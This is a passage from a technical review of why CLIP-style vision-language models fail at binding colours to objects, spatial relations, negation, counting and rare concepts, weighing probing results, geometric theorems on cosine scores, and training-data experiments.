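In another test, the probe had to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Red, green, sphere and cube are all present whether or not the red sphere is there, so a list of the concepts in the picture isn't enough to detect it. Probes on CLIP's embeddings scored above 80% with up to 35 objects, although each score rests on only 100 test images. CLIP's own caption matching stayed at chance, as did probes on an untrained encoder.

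### Whether the binding follows a rule

A follow-up by the same group makes the picture less favourable to CLIP. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, asked how CLIP builds the embedding of a scene from its parts. They found that it is close to a sum of vectors, one for each object:

f(red cube, blue sphere) ≈ u(red cube) + u(blue sphere).

They estimated each object's vector by averaging the embeddings of all the scenes that contain it. On the animal images, sums of these vectors accounted for 75% of the variation in CLIP's image embeddings, or 84% when each object had separate vectors for first and second place in the scene.

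Scene embeddings can also be edited by adding and subtracting object vectors. In CLEVR, subtracting the vector for a red cube and adding the one for a green cube gave an embedding whose nearest neighbour was the intended scene in almost every case, if the two objects in the scene shared neither colour nor shape. When they shared one, the edit succeeded only 38% of the time. Subtracting both object vectors from a scene's embedding reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying the objects from 96% to 1%, so the probes seem to rely on these vectors.

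An object's vector can in turn be split into a part for each concept and a remainder:

u(red cube) = u(red) + u(cube) + r(red, cube).

If the remainder were always zero, a red cube with a blue sphere would have the same embedding as a blue cube with a red sphere, because both embeddings would be sums of the same four concept vectors. All the information about binding is therefore in the remainders. The encoder might compute them by a rule, or it might have learned a separate remainder for every pair in its training data.

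Multiplication is a simple example of such a rule. Let red and cube count as 1, blue and sphere as −1, and let the remainder be the product of colour and shape. The red cube and the blue sphere then contribute 1 + 1 = 2, and the swapped scene, with a red sphere and a blue cube, contributes −1 − 1 = −2. An encoder with this rule could compute the remainder for a pair it was not trained on, because it would need only the colour's number and the shape's.

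To look for a rule, Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from the names of its colours and shapes. They tested the networks on scenes made only of objects left out of training. Probes trained on real embeddings recovered the right colours and shapes from the best predictions for CLIP's image encoder 97% of the time, but the right objects only 17% of the time. The figure for objects was 21% for the text encoder and 10% for DINOv2. Since DINOv2 isn't trained on captions, caption training can't be the whole reason for the missing rule.

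The linear correction has the same limit. In the experiments above, Koishigarina and colleagues withheld combinations of two objects, but every pair of colour and shape occurred somewhere in training. When they used an earlier dataset that withholds some pairs entirely, such as brown cubes, the corrected model scored 1.29%. It scored 94.3% after they reshuffled the same data so that every pair appeared in training. Retraining CLIP itself had yielded 0.25% on the withheld pairs.

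So the claim that the information is present holds for pairs used to train the probe or the correction. This is useful for sorting pictures of known products, but people usually take telling which colour goes with which shape to include pairs that are new.

Even for familiar pairs, training accounts for only part of the probe's accuracy. Uselis and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on an image encoder with random weights, and it identified the objects in 71% of scenes, compared with 96% for CLIP. (An appendix reports 88% for CLIP on the animal images.) When a scene contains two objects and little else, any reasonable processing of the pixels preserves much of the information about the pairing. The search for a red sphere is better evidence of what CLIP's training contributes, because the untrained encoder failed at it.

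The case against a rule also has a gap, because some of CLIP's poor result may come from a shortage of examples. The CLEVR scenes contain 24 kinds of object and the animal images 96, so the prediction networks had at most about 86 examples to learn from. Uselis and colleagues contrast CLIP with models of their own for which prediction worked, but those had at least 400 kinds of object.

Those models show that CLIP's design allows binding. Each had two encoders and a cosine score, as CLIP does, and learned from artificial scenes of up to two objects. With 400 possible objects, the models handled unseen ones well once training covered about half of them. With 125,000, accuracy on unseen objects went from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage rose from 30% to 40%. Multiplying concept vectors together predicted these models' embeddings well, but the same formula identified almost no objects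 for CLIP. Most of the models read lists of symbols, but the main results also held for encoders that learned from noisy pictures of coloured squares. The models both recognised concepts and bound them, although Kang and colleagues had argued in 2025 that these two abilities conflict in embedding spaces like CLIP's.

However, their training was much more demanding than CLIP's because it explicitly targeted whole objects and used swapped objects as wrong answers. Web captions seldom require a model to distinguish a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere.

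*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) attributes the failure to the image encoder. The researchers recorded 24,576 neurons in CLIP on 500 pictures of simple shapes and found that many of the most selective neurons respond to several features at once. One responds to circles, squares and the colour pink. Pairs of features that share more neurons also lie closer together in the final embedding and are easier to confuse, though the researchers call this correlation weak. Sharing neurons need not cause errors, because a probe can separate overlapping directions, and the 96% result shows that colours and shapes remain separable in simple scenes.

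They also traced CLIP's score for "a green square" back to the image and found that it depended on both a red square and a green circle. This doesn't show that the encoder is at fault either, because the score already includes the comparison with the caption.

### Left, right and fine detail

The evidence on position comes from connecting CLIP's image encoder to a different model. LLaVA-1.5 keeps the encoder frozen and passes the activations of all 576 image patches to a language model, whereas CLIP itself matches images to captions using a single summary vector for each image. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2025) gave both models the same matching problems. They scored LLaVA by asking it whether the image shows what a caption describes and taking the probability it assigned to "Yes".

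What's Up, their main benchmark, has photographs of the same two objects in different arrangements, such as a mug to the left of a plate and a mug to the right of it. A model gets credit for a pair only if it matches both photographs to the right captions, so random guessing scores 25%. Choosing the caption with the more common wording doesn't help, because each caption is right for one photograph and wrong for the other.

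CLIP solved 1.9% of the left-right pairs in one half of the benchmark, while LLaVA solved 93.2%. For pairs testing "on" and "under", the scores were 23.3% and 52.4%. The difference was smaller on fine detail. CLIP solved 14.0% of MMVP, whose image pairs have nearly identical CLIP embeddings, and LLaVA solved 36.0%. On the version with short captions, they solved 20.7% and 49.6%.

LLaVA's language model receives only the patch activations, not the photograph, so whatever distinguishes the two arrangements must be in those activations. LLaVA differs from CLIP in its training data, text model and the way it reads images. Li and colleagues changed these one at a time. The table gives the percentage of left/right pairs solved in each half of What's Up.

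| Model | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP as trained | 1.9 | 10.8 |
| CLIP, further trained on LLaVA's data | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| CLIP with patches, trained on LLaVA's data | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| The same, with the position of each patch | 22.3 | 20.6 |
| The same, with position and a stronger text encoder | 10.7 | 15.7 |
| LLaVA, retrained by a cheaper method | 68.9 | 78.4 |
| The same, with only CLIP's summary vector | 8.7 | 4.9 |

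Limiting LLaVA to the summary vector removed nearly all of its advantage, even though its language model and training data stayed the same. Patches are therefore necessary, at least for this model, but not sufficient. CLIP with patches and positions still scored below chance, and using a stronger text encoder gave worse results.

Another experiment suggests that what CLIP lacked was a question about the picture. Li and colleagues turned LLaVA into a model that, like CLIP, outputs embeddings and compares them by cosine. When its prompt included a question about the picture, it solved 95.1% of the pairs in the first half and all of those in the second, compared with 0% and 2.0% without the question. With a question, the model can give more weight to the relevant patches before it reduces the picture to one vector. CLIP has to produce the same vector whether someone wants to know a dog's breed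 or which side of the table it is on.

A language model can determine that the mug is to the left of the plate even if the encoder hasn't computed that relation. If one patch's activations encode "mug" and another's encode "plate", the language model can compare the patches' positions in the list. A probe that can make this comparison could also recover the relation, though a linear probe might not.

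The finding about training data is weaker than the one about patches. Li and colleagues froze the image encoder in most runs, used modest batch sizes and did not train any CLIP model from scratch. Their result rules out a quick repair with LLaVA's data, but training on better data from the start might still produce a better summary vector.

Koishigarina and colleagues came closer to testing the summary vector itself. They trained their linear correction on half of What's Up and tested it on the other half, where accuracy rose from 31% to 54%. CLIP had to choose among four captions for each image, such as left, right, on and under. A model that could only tell side-by-side arrangements from vertical ones, and guessed between the two remaining captions, would get 50%. The improvement therefore shows that the summary vector holds some information about arrangement, but that information may not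 distinguish left from right.

The patches helped less with fine detail, and LLaVA still failed on nearly two thirds of the MMVP pairs. Some of these failures probably start in the encoder, since Han and colleagues improved LLaVA's MMVP score by giving it a better one. Others arise later, since Li and colleagues gained about 6% by changing only how LLaVA picks its words, to give the image more weight.

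### When the language model is the weak part

LLaVA's success with left and right shows that a language model can extract more than CLIP's matching does. On other tasks, the language model can fail to use information that the image encoder provides. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Fu and colleagues compared vision-language models with simple direct readouts of their own image encoders. On tasks such as judging depth and finding the same point in two pictures, the complete models did much worse than the readouts and sometimes fell close to chance. The researchers traced most of the loss to the language model, because the information was still accessible inside the complete model.

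A vision-language model can also fail to connect a concept that its image encoder and language model each have. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, trained LLaVA-1.5 with an image encoder that had learned only to classify ImageNet photographs. Before joining the encoder to the language model, they removed a few concepts, including pizza, umbrella and toothbrush, from the paired images and text. The encoder could classify these objects, and the language model could write about them.

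The combined model named the withheld concepts in 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when the training data included them. In a smaller model that matched images to captions, the figures were 3.8% and 81.0%.

In its wrong answers, the model described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust and an umbrella as a colourful kite held by a woman. Much of the visual information evidently reached the language model, which had no training that linked it to the right word. The score depends on whether the answer contains that word, so it measures the model's ability to name an object more than its ability to see it.

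Gideoni and colleagues attribute such failures to a mismatch between the two kinds of representation, which they expect to persist however large models become. Their argument starts from a theorem. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the image vectors of some concepts, and w₁, w₂ and so on their text vectors. A linear map can carry each image vector to its text vector if and only if every linear relation among the image vectors also holds among the text vectors:

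if a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … = 0, then a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … = 0.

If a linear map connected image vectors to text vectors, it would preserve addition. If the image vector for "zebra" equaled "horse" plus "stripes", the text vectors would have to add up in the same way. The researchers tested 15,455 analogies, such as king to queen as man to woman. The right answer was among the top ten results more than 75% of the time for text models and less than 45% of the time for vision models. The researchers conclude that no linear map connects the image and text vectors.

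That conclusion goes too far for models like LLaVA. If a relation holds among the text vectors and fails among the image vectors, the theorem rules out a linear map from text to images. LLaVA needs a map from images to text, which can discard whatever is found only in the image vectors. In the paper's own example, four concepts have the vectors 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one space and (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2) in the other. No linear map leads from the first space to the second, but keeping only the first number of each pair is a linear map from the second to the first. A simpler explanation for the pizza result is that if the image vector for pizza is not a combination of the vectors seen in training, the training data do not determine where a linear map should send it.

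Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different image encoders. Versions whose image and text representations were more alike did better on four benchmarks of known failures, including MMVP. The correlation was close to zero on two benchmarks that mainly require reasoning, so better encoders doing better at everything does not fully explain the pattern. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that repairing the mismatch reduces the failures.

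### Where the fault lies for each concept

For colour, the evidence points to the matching step. CLIP seldom labels a grey image "grey", but grey is one of the eight colours in the CLEVR scenes, and Uselis and colleagues' probes recovered which colours and shapes were present with close to 100% accuracy, so the embedding must distinguish grey from the other colours. Those scenes contain no white or black objects, so white and black need the same test. It is still unexplained why CLIP tends to give a printed colour word instead of the colour shown. One could train a colour probe on plain images and then test it on images with misleading words. If the probe still identified the colour, the matching would be at fault. If the probe also gave the printed word, the encoder would have mixed the word with the colour.

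CLIP's binding errors on familiar pairs of colour and shape in simple scenes come from the matching step, and a linear correction repairs them. For new pairs, the fault seems to lie in both encoders, which lack a common rule for binding. To settle this, researchers could repeat the correction with several hundred kinds of object instead of 24, withhold some pairs entirely and gradually increase the share seen in training. If accuracy on the withheld pairs climbs, the earlier failures came from too few examples. If it stays near zero, CLIP's embeddings contain no rule that a linear correction can find.

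CLIP's patch activations encode whether an object is on the left or right, but problems arise when CLIP condenses them into one summary vector. It is unclear whether that vector still distinguishes left from right. Uselis and colleagues' sums of vectors fitted better when each animal had separate vectors for first and second place. This would suggest that the summary vector does keep the distinction, if those places correspond to left and right in the picture. A direct test would be to train a linear probe on the summary vector and test it on photographs of objects that were not in the probe's training data.

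CLIP probably lacks some information about the number of objects in a scene and fails to use some of what it has. In Gong and colleagues' results, a linear probe gave the right number about twice as often as CLIP's zero-shot answers did, so the matching step leaves some of this information unused. But the probe also failed on most scenes. Running it on the patches as well as the summary vector, with an untrained encoder for comparison, would show where the rest of the information is lost. The text encoder needs a separate test, because Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that it misses numerical details.

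CLIP's errors on **negation** must come from the text encoder or from the matching of text to images, since the image encoder's part is simple. To reject the caption "a beach with no dog" for a photo that contains a dog, the image encoder only has to register the dog, which it does well. The evidence so far doesn't show which of the other two is at fault. A probe could help separate them if it were trained on caption embeddings to tell "a dog but no cat" from "a cat but no dog". The two captions contain the same words, so the probe could succeed only if the embedding recorded which animal was negated. If it succeeded on animals that weren't in its training data, a linear correction like the one for colours would be worth trying. If it failed, the next step would be to probe the text encoder's earlier layers to see whether the information was ever there.

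## Whether gaps come from the training data or from geometry

Locating a fault in CLIP's matching step or in one of its encoders doesn't explain its cause. The training captions may seldom have required anything better, or a single cosine between two vectors may be unable to do everything people want from it, however good the captions are. Developers should collect different captions in the first case and change how CLIP scores a match in the second.

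### Rare concepts

The data account is most plausible for concepts that seldom occur in the training data at all. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how strongly accuracy depends on the number of examples. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, including class names such as "goldfish" and nouns from captions. They then looked for each concept in five training collections of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs:

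1. Reduce the words in every caption to their dictionary forms and index them, so that each word points to the captions that contain it. For a concept of several words, keep only the captions that contain all of them.
2. Run an image-tagging model, RAM++, over the training images to find those that show the concept.
3. Count the pairs that appear on both lists.

The third step matters because captions often don't match their images. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection, the image and caption shared no listed concept.

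Udandarao and colleagues compared these counts with the zero-shot accuracy of ten CLIP models. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count n:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ n.

Suppose a model gets 40% of the images right for concepts with 1,000 training pairs and 50% for concepts with 10,000. If accuracy keeps rising ten points with each tenfold increase in pairs, reaching 60% takes 100,000 pairs and reaching 70% takes a million. The first ten-point gain takes 9,000 extra pairs, and the third takes 900,000.

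The relation held when the researchers removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million. Accuracy was lower overall but still rose with the logarithm of the count. The relation also held for models trained only on synthetic images and captions. However, the points on the line are averages over groups of concepts with similar counts, so the line is weak evidence about any one concept. The researchers also did not set the counts by experiment, so the relation may arise partly because common things are easier to recognise.

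More than two thirds of the concepts made up a negligible share of the collections, and mostly the same concepts were rare in all of them. Udandarao and colleagues therefore built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest, such as eggnog, wormsnake and tropical kingbird, with 130,000 images. They ran 40 CLIP models on it, and all did worse than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap seemed to narrow among larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

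Some of the 20 points may have little to do with rarity, because telling a wormsnake from other small snakes is harder than telling a goldfish from a piano. It is also unclear from a low zero-shot score whether the image encoder fails to represent a wormsnake's distinctive features or represents them but the model doesn't link them to the name. A linear probe trained on some of the test images would help distinguish these two cases.

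### Familiar concepts in unfamiliar company

Rarity can also affect combinations. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, asked whether CLIP recognises a common object less well beside something that seldom accompanies it. They counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million pairs, and scored each pair of words by its pointwise mutual information:

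PMI(c₁, c₂) = log [ p(c₁, c₂) / (p(c₁) p(c₂)) ].

If one caption in 100 contains "dog" and one in 1,000 contains "broom", one in 100,000 would contain both by chance. If one in 10,000 actually does, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3. Dividing by the words' separate frequencies keeps a pair from scoring low just because one word is rare.

Qu and Xie used an image generator to draw 200,000 pairs, each an ImageNet object and a companion, and tested whether CLIP could name the ImageNet object. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, again calculated from group averages.

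The generator may have caused some of this difference, since generators omit or distort certain concepts even when their training data include them. Qu and Xie found the unusual images realistic, and they also repeated the test on real photographs by pasting a small picture of a companion object at a random position on ImageNet images. The difference was still 10 points, with a correlation of 0.75. Both results could mean that an unfamiliar companion interferes with CLIP's recognition of the main object, or that a familiar one helps, as a leash might help CLIP recognize a dog. If familiar companions help, CLIP recognizes the object by itself less well than its scores on ordinary photographs suggested.

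The difference was only slightly smaller in larger models, falling from 14.8 points in the smallest of four CLIP models trained on LAION-400M to 13.4 in the largest. Training on edited photographs cut it from 10 points to 1 on new edited photographs, but hardly changed it on the generated images. CLIP had apparently learned to handle pasted pictures, but not unusual pairs in general.

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on images whose combinations of objects never occurred in its training data. They found that how often each object appeared in that data accurately predicted CLIP's performance. They reached the more favourable conclusion that CLIP learns objects separately and recombines them without difficulty.

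The two results can both be right. Wiedemer and colleagues show that a new combination of common objects is easier for CLIP than a new combination of rare ones. The new combination of common objects could still be harder than a familiar combination of equally common objects, which is the comparison relevant to Qu and Xie's result. Both studies concern which objects a picture contains, so their results don't cover which colour belongs to which object.

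### What people leave out of captions

A concept can be rare in captions even when it is obvious in millions of photographs. People who caption a picture of a cat and a dog seldom write that the cat is to the left of the dog, and they have no reason to mention animals that aren't there. Linguists expect this, because speakers usually give only as much information as the listener needs.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimated how often captions supply four kinds of information. They searched LAION-2B, a larger public collection of about two billion image-caption pairs, for words such as "right of", then checked 100 hits of each kind by hand to exclude phrases such as "right of way". The table shows their estimates alongside the accuracy of two OpenCLIP models (public versions of CLIP) trained on LAION data. All figures are percentages.

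| Information | Share of captions | ViT-B/32 | ViT-H/14 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1 | 30.6 | 26.0 | 25.0 |
| Number | 1.7 | 43.4 | 60.0 | 11.1 |
| Negation | 0.1 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 25.0 |
| Before or after an event | 0.2 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 |

The negation scores are below chance because three of the four captions in each question deny an attribute that the object has, such as "a photo of an apple that is not red" for a red apple. A model that ignores "not" picks one of those three and gets the question wrong. The counting scores may be somewhat too high because the counting images come from LAION.

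Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million, which would be plenty for an ordinary object. Kamath and colleagues argue that these concepts need more examples because their appearance varies so much. Black shoes and a black horse share a colour, but a scene from before a game looks nothing like one from before an exam.

More of the same data doesn't seem to help much. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to two billion image-text pairs. Counting improved with scale, negation improved very slightly, and position and time did not improve. They extrapolate that reaching human accuracy would take an impractical amount of computation, though they concede that such trends can break at larger scales. Adding translated captions from other languages did not help overall, so the omissions are not unique to English speakers.

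Rewriting the captions with a language model is a more promising remedy, but the result depends on the model's instructions and accuracy. GPT-4 wrote much of the training text for LLaVA-1.5, with instructions to mention counts and positions. About 12% of the text contained counting words, but only 6% correctly counted something visible in the image. Captions written by people for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, reached 10% without such instructions. A newer model would presumably make fewer mistakes.

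People supply the missing information when asked. Kamath and colleagues had annotators caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With COCO's instructions, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% referred to time. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, 52% contained a negation and 44% referred to time. Asking for one kind did not produce the others, and longer captions mainly contained more of what people already mentioned.

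The evidence that such captions improve a model is weaker. Raising the share of counting examples in LLaVA-1.5's further training from 7% to 39% increased its counting score from 50.7% to 54.4%. Two vision-language models from 2024, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Flash, answered more than 98% of the position questions correctly, though no model in the comparison exceeded 65% on negation. Better captions may explain their success on position, but these models also don't reduce the match between image and text to one cosine, so the result is also consistent with the geometric account.

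### The theorem about cosine scores

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, present CLIP's failures as a matter of geometry. They claim that no space scored by cosine similarity can correctly do any two of the following at the same time:

- represent basic descriptions and image content,
- bind attributes to objects,
- represent locations and spatial relations,
- represent negation.

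The proofs cover less than this. Each shows that basic description conflicts with one of the other three, so a conflict between, say, binding and negation would need a separate proof.

The argument assumes that every image and caption becomes a single vector of length 1. It also assumes ideal encoders, which can put any image or caption in the right place, so better training data could not improve them. Finally, it assumes a simplified world with no more kinds of object than there are numbers in the embedding, where no kind is a subclass of another and each has one representative image and one name. Any conflict in this simplified world would also occur in the real one, which contains it.

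A set of inequalities defines each ability. For basic description, a picture of a car and a ball must score higher with "car" than with the name of anything not in the picture, and two pictures of cars in different colours must be closer together than pictures of different objects. For binding, a picture of a red car must be closer to "red" than a picture of a black car is, and a picture of a red car and a black ball must not have the same embedding as one of a black car and a red ball.

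The proof for binding goes as follows, with i for an image embedding and t for a text embedding:

1. Place the picture of a car and a ball where it is as similar as possible to the pictures of each alone and as dissimilar as possible to all other objects. If the vectors of all the objects roughly cancel out, the best direction is i(car) + i(ball).
2. Treat a colour as a small shift towards its name, so that i(red car) = (1 − δ) i(car) + p t(red), where δ is small.
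3. Choose objects that have no typical colour. The shift p for red is then the same for the car and the ball, and so is the shift q for black.
4. Combine the coloured objects as in step 1. Up to a scaling factor, the red car with the black ball gives

(1 − δ)(i(car) + i(ball)) + p t(red) + q t(black).

The black car with the red ball gives the same sum. The two pictures have one embedding, which contradicts the condition for binding.

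Adding the codes for two objects can erase which features belong together. Suppose a code has four numbers, which stand for red, blue, cube and sphere, in that order. A red cube is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue sphere is (0, 1, 0, 1), and together they add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). A blue cube (0, 1, 1, 0) and a red sphere (1, 0, 0, 1) have the same sum, so no scoring rule applied to the sum can tell the two scenes apart.

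### What the theorem rules out

The conclusion depends on steps 1 and 2, and neither follows from the inequalities. The inequalities only require a picture to be closer to some captions than to others, and many placements besides the one selected in step 1 satisfy them. Step 2 makes the shift for "red" the same for every object, so nothing in the embedding can depend on the pairing of color with object, and the proof nearly assumes its conclusion.

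A single cosine can reflect both a scene's contents and its pairing of colors with shapes if the code has a fifth number, equal to 0.1 for a red cube or a blue sphere and −0.1 for a blue cube or a red sphere. The scene with a red cube and a blue sphere becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.2), and the scene with a blue cube and a red sphere becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, −0.2). If each caption has the same vector as its scene, the cosine is 1 for the right caption and 3.96 / 4.04 ≈ 0.98 for the wrong one. Both scenes also have a cosine of about 0.5 with "cube", coded as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and 0 with an absent object that has its own number.

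In the supplement to *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang and colleagues checked step 2 by adding random noise to the shift. The two swapped scenes still had a cosine close to 1. But their condition only requires a cosine below 1, and the code above works with a cosine of 0.98.

*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) restates the requirements for description and binding and gives a general proof that vectors meeting them exist for scenes with up to half as many objects as the embedding has dimensions. A 512-dimensional embedding can therefore handle up to 256 objects. Any proof that cosine scores cannot bind must add an assumption. The result does not show that training would find these vectors, and the difference between the right and wrong scores could be very small.

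Lo doesn't treat negation or position, but the proofs for these have the same weakness. For negation, Kang and colleagues derive that the best place for "not chair" is exactly opposite a picture of a chair. "Not chair" and "not penguin" are then no closer to each other than "chair" and "penguin" are, although far more pictures fit both negations than show both a chair and a penguin. Other placements avoid this. For example, let "chair" be (1, 0, 0) and "penguin" (0, 1, 0), with the same vectors for their pictures, and let "not chair" be (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and "not penguin" (0, −0.6, 0.8). The two negations have a cosine of 0.64, while "chair" and "penguin" have a cosine of 0. A picture of a chair scores −0.6 with "not chair" and 0 with "penguin". These vectors meet all three of the paper's conditions for negation, and basic description still works.

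In the proof for position, two of the three pictures point in exactly opposite directions, so the third cannot be close to both. But if "left of", "right of", "on the left" and "on the right" each have their own number, the third picture can share one number with each of the others.

The theorem holds for encoders that build every scene by adding fixed vectors for its objects and attributes. CLIP comes close to this, but its embeddings also have a component that depends on which attribute goes with which object. Kang and colleagues argue that a new scoring rule for the existing embeddings cannot work if two scenes with swapped attributes have the same embedding. CLIP gives such scenes different embeddings, and the linear map of Koishigarina and colleagues uses that difference. The map still produces a cosine score, apart from a rescaling of the caption vectors, so its 95% accuracy on simple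 scenes is direct evidence that a single cosine can bind colours to objects.

The map's failure on new pairs of colour and shape is also consistent with this explanation, since CLIP seems to have no common rule for computing the remainders. The theorem doesn't cover the activations of individual patches, which could encode every position and pairing in the image even if the final vector encoded none.

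Geometry may still limit more complicated descriptions, such as "the dog beside the man who is holding the red cup". Lo studied codes that combine the vectors of two or more parts into a phrase, then combine phrases into longer phrases. With b parts at each of D levels, swapping two parts at the bottom changes the score by 2/b^D. With two parts per level, the change is 1 at one level, 1/4 at three and 1/32 at six. In simulations with vectors of 512 numbers, the change stood out clearly from random interference only up to two levels. The limit applies only to codes built this way, and Lo's proof for embeddings of finite length relies on one unproven estimate.

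### Scoring patches against words

Kang and colleagues replace the single cosine with a grid of cosines, one for each pairing of an image vector with a text vector. An image supplies 197 vectors, one for each of its 196 patches and one for the summary, and a caption supplies up to 30, one for each word or part of a word. The method then overwrites the rows for words such as "left of" and "not" with fixed random patterns, one per word, because CLIP's vectors for these words carry little useful information. A small convolutional network computes a score from the grid. They keep CLIP frozen and train only this network on about 20,000 examples, which include captions with swapped attributes, reversed positions and negations.

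The table compares CLIP ViT-B/16 with the version of the remedy trained on COCO photographs, in per cent.

| Test | CLIP | Patches against words | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour binding, CLEVR | 20.2 | 39.9 | 25.0 |
| Colour binding, natural objects | 63.1 | 95.7 | 50.0 |
| Position, What's Up | 30.5 | 63.7 | 25.0 |
| Position, COCO | 48.9 | 72.4 | 50.0 |
| Negation, NegBench (COCO) | 41.5 | 48.6 | 25.0 |
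| Negation, NegBench (VOC) | 37.9 | 49.0 | 25.0 |

The gains in position are substantial and agree with the earlier evidence from LLaVA. Negation improved less, and a version trained on synthetic images scored slightly below CLIP on negation. Colour binding on CLEVR is still wrong most of the time. The method also lowers accuracy in ordinary classification, from 67.7% to 43.7% on 102 kinds of flower, but only from 82.6% to 79.2% on a broader set of objects. A search engine using it would have to compute a grid of nearly 6,000 cosines for every image, instead of comparing one stored vector per image with the query.

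The remedy changes both the training examples and the score, so the gains alone don't show that the single cosine was at fault. Kang and colleagues tried to control for this by training CLIP on their synthetic examples and training a small network to score pairs of CLIP's final embeddings. Both stayed near chance on position. This suggests that the gains came from using patches, but CLIP's extra training was brief and may have changed only its last layers. Koishigarina and colleagues' linear map did recover some information about position from the final embeddings when trained on photographs like those in the test.

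### Which training experiment separates them

The two accounts barely conflict over rare objects, because a shortage of examples explains why CLIP struggles with wormsnakes, while the theorem does not. The theorem also does not explain why a dog should be harder to recognise beside a broom than beside a lead. Kang and colleagues exclude counting from their analysis.

For binding, position and negation, both accounts predict that CLIP as it is will fail, but they differ on what better training data would do. On the training-data account, a model with CLIP's design and cosine scoring should succeed once it is trained on captions that require the missing distinction, whereas on the geometric account it should fail with any captions, or succeed only by getting worse at basic description.

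Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, ran this experiment for binding. They trained small CLIP models from scratch on synthetic pictures of digits that vary in colour, size, thickness and other attributes. Four properties of the data were under their control:

- how many pictures show two digits instead of one,
- how many captions describe both,
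- how many attributes a caption gives for each digit,
- how often one digit stands out, so that the caption always mentions it, and mentions it first.

For the "realistic" setting, they estimated these properties from 100 web images and their captions. For the "ideal" setting, they used the values that worked best. In the test, a model chose between the right caption and one with an attribute swapped, and they counted only images in which the model had recognised the attribute of both digits. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows four of the attributes, with the smallest and largest training setups for each kind of data.

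| Data | Batch size | Embedding length | Colour | Size | Rotation | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 16 | 32 | 50.5 | 54.5 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| Realistic | 256 | 256 | 54.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 | 55.4 |
| Ideal | 16 | 32 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 90.0 |
| Ideal | 256 | 256 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 99.4 |

For simple scenes, the evidence favours training data over geometry as the source of the gaps. With ideal data, a single cosine similarity was enough for both recognition and binding, even with only 32 numbers in the embedding. With realistic data, a longer embedding and larger batches made little difference to colour. The larger models of Uselis and colleagues also learned to bind once their training covered enough combinations.

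The effect of caption length shows why models learn so little about binding from ordinary captions. Accuracy was highest when captions gave a moderate number of attributes. There is little to bind when captions give too few, and when they give too many, hardly any two pictures have the same list of words, so a model can find the right caption from the list alone without learning which attribute belongs where.

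Lo calculates how little training penalises a model for ignoring pairings. Suppose training compares the right caption with one wrong caption at a time, and a fraction π of the wrong captions contain exactly the same words as the right one. A model that ignores pairings then has an average loss at most about π log 2 higher than one that gets them right. If π is one in a million, the difference is at most about 0.0000007, so training gives the better model almost no advantage. Real CLIP training compares each image with thousands of captions, so a swapped caption is more likely to appear, but larger batches hardly helped with colour in Gurung and colleagues' experiments.

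Lo also found that existing models place captions with swapped colours much closer together than they could. The measurement compares two such captions with a neutral caption that only lists the same words. Their distances from the neutral caption set a ceiling on how far apart the two can be, and so on how differently any image can score them. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the ceiling was 1.13 on average and the actual distance 0.29. All 18 text encoders Lo tested reached only 25% to 35% of their ceilings. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained with swapped captions, came closest, but it also differs from the others in how much of the network that training changed and on which data.

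Gurung and colleagues used few kinds of object and never more than two in a picture, so their result doesn't settle how well one cosine copes with a crowded street. Nor does it cover position or negation. (The failed attempt to teach CLIP left from right with LLaVA's data did not train a model from scratch.)

The experiment for position would train two models from scratch on the same pictures, with captions that state where things are. One model would score each match with a single cosine between an image vector and a caption vector, and the other would compare a grid of image patches with the caption's words. Both would then be tested on arrangements of objects withheld from training and on ordinary recognition. If the single-cosine model succeeds at both tests, the old captions were the problem. If it stays near chance on the arrangements while the grid model succeeds, compressing the picture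 into one vector is the more likely cause. Repeating the comparison with longer embeddings and more objects would show whether the single vector lacks capacity or training fails to use the capacity it has. The same design would work for negation, with captions that correctly say what a picture does not contain.

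## What can be proved about the activations

The claim that a trained model's activations lack some information needs its own proof, whatever caused the gap. A few such proofs exist, but each covers only certain images, layers or readers. A reader is anything that takes a layer's activations as input, such as a probe, the network's later layers or an attached language model.

### Two images with identical activations

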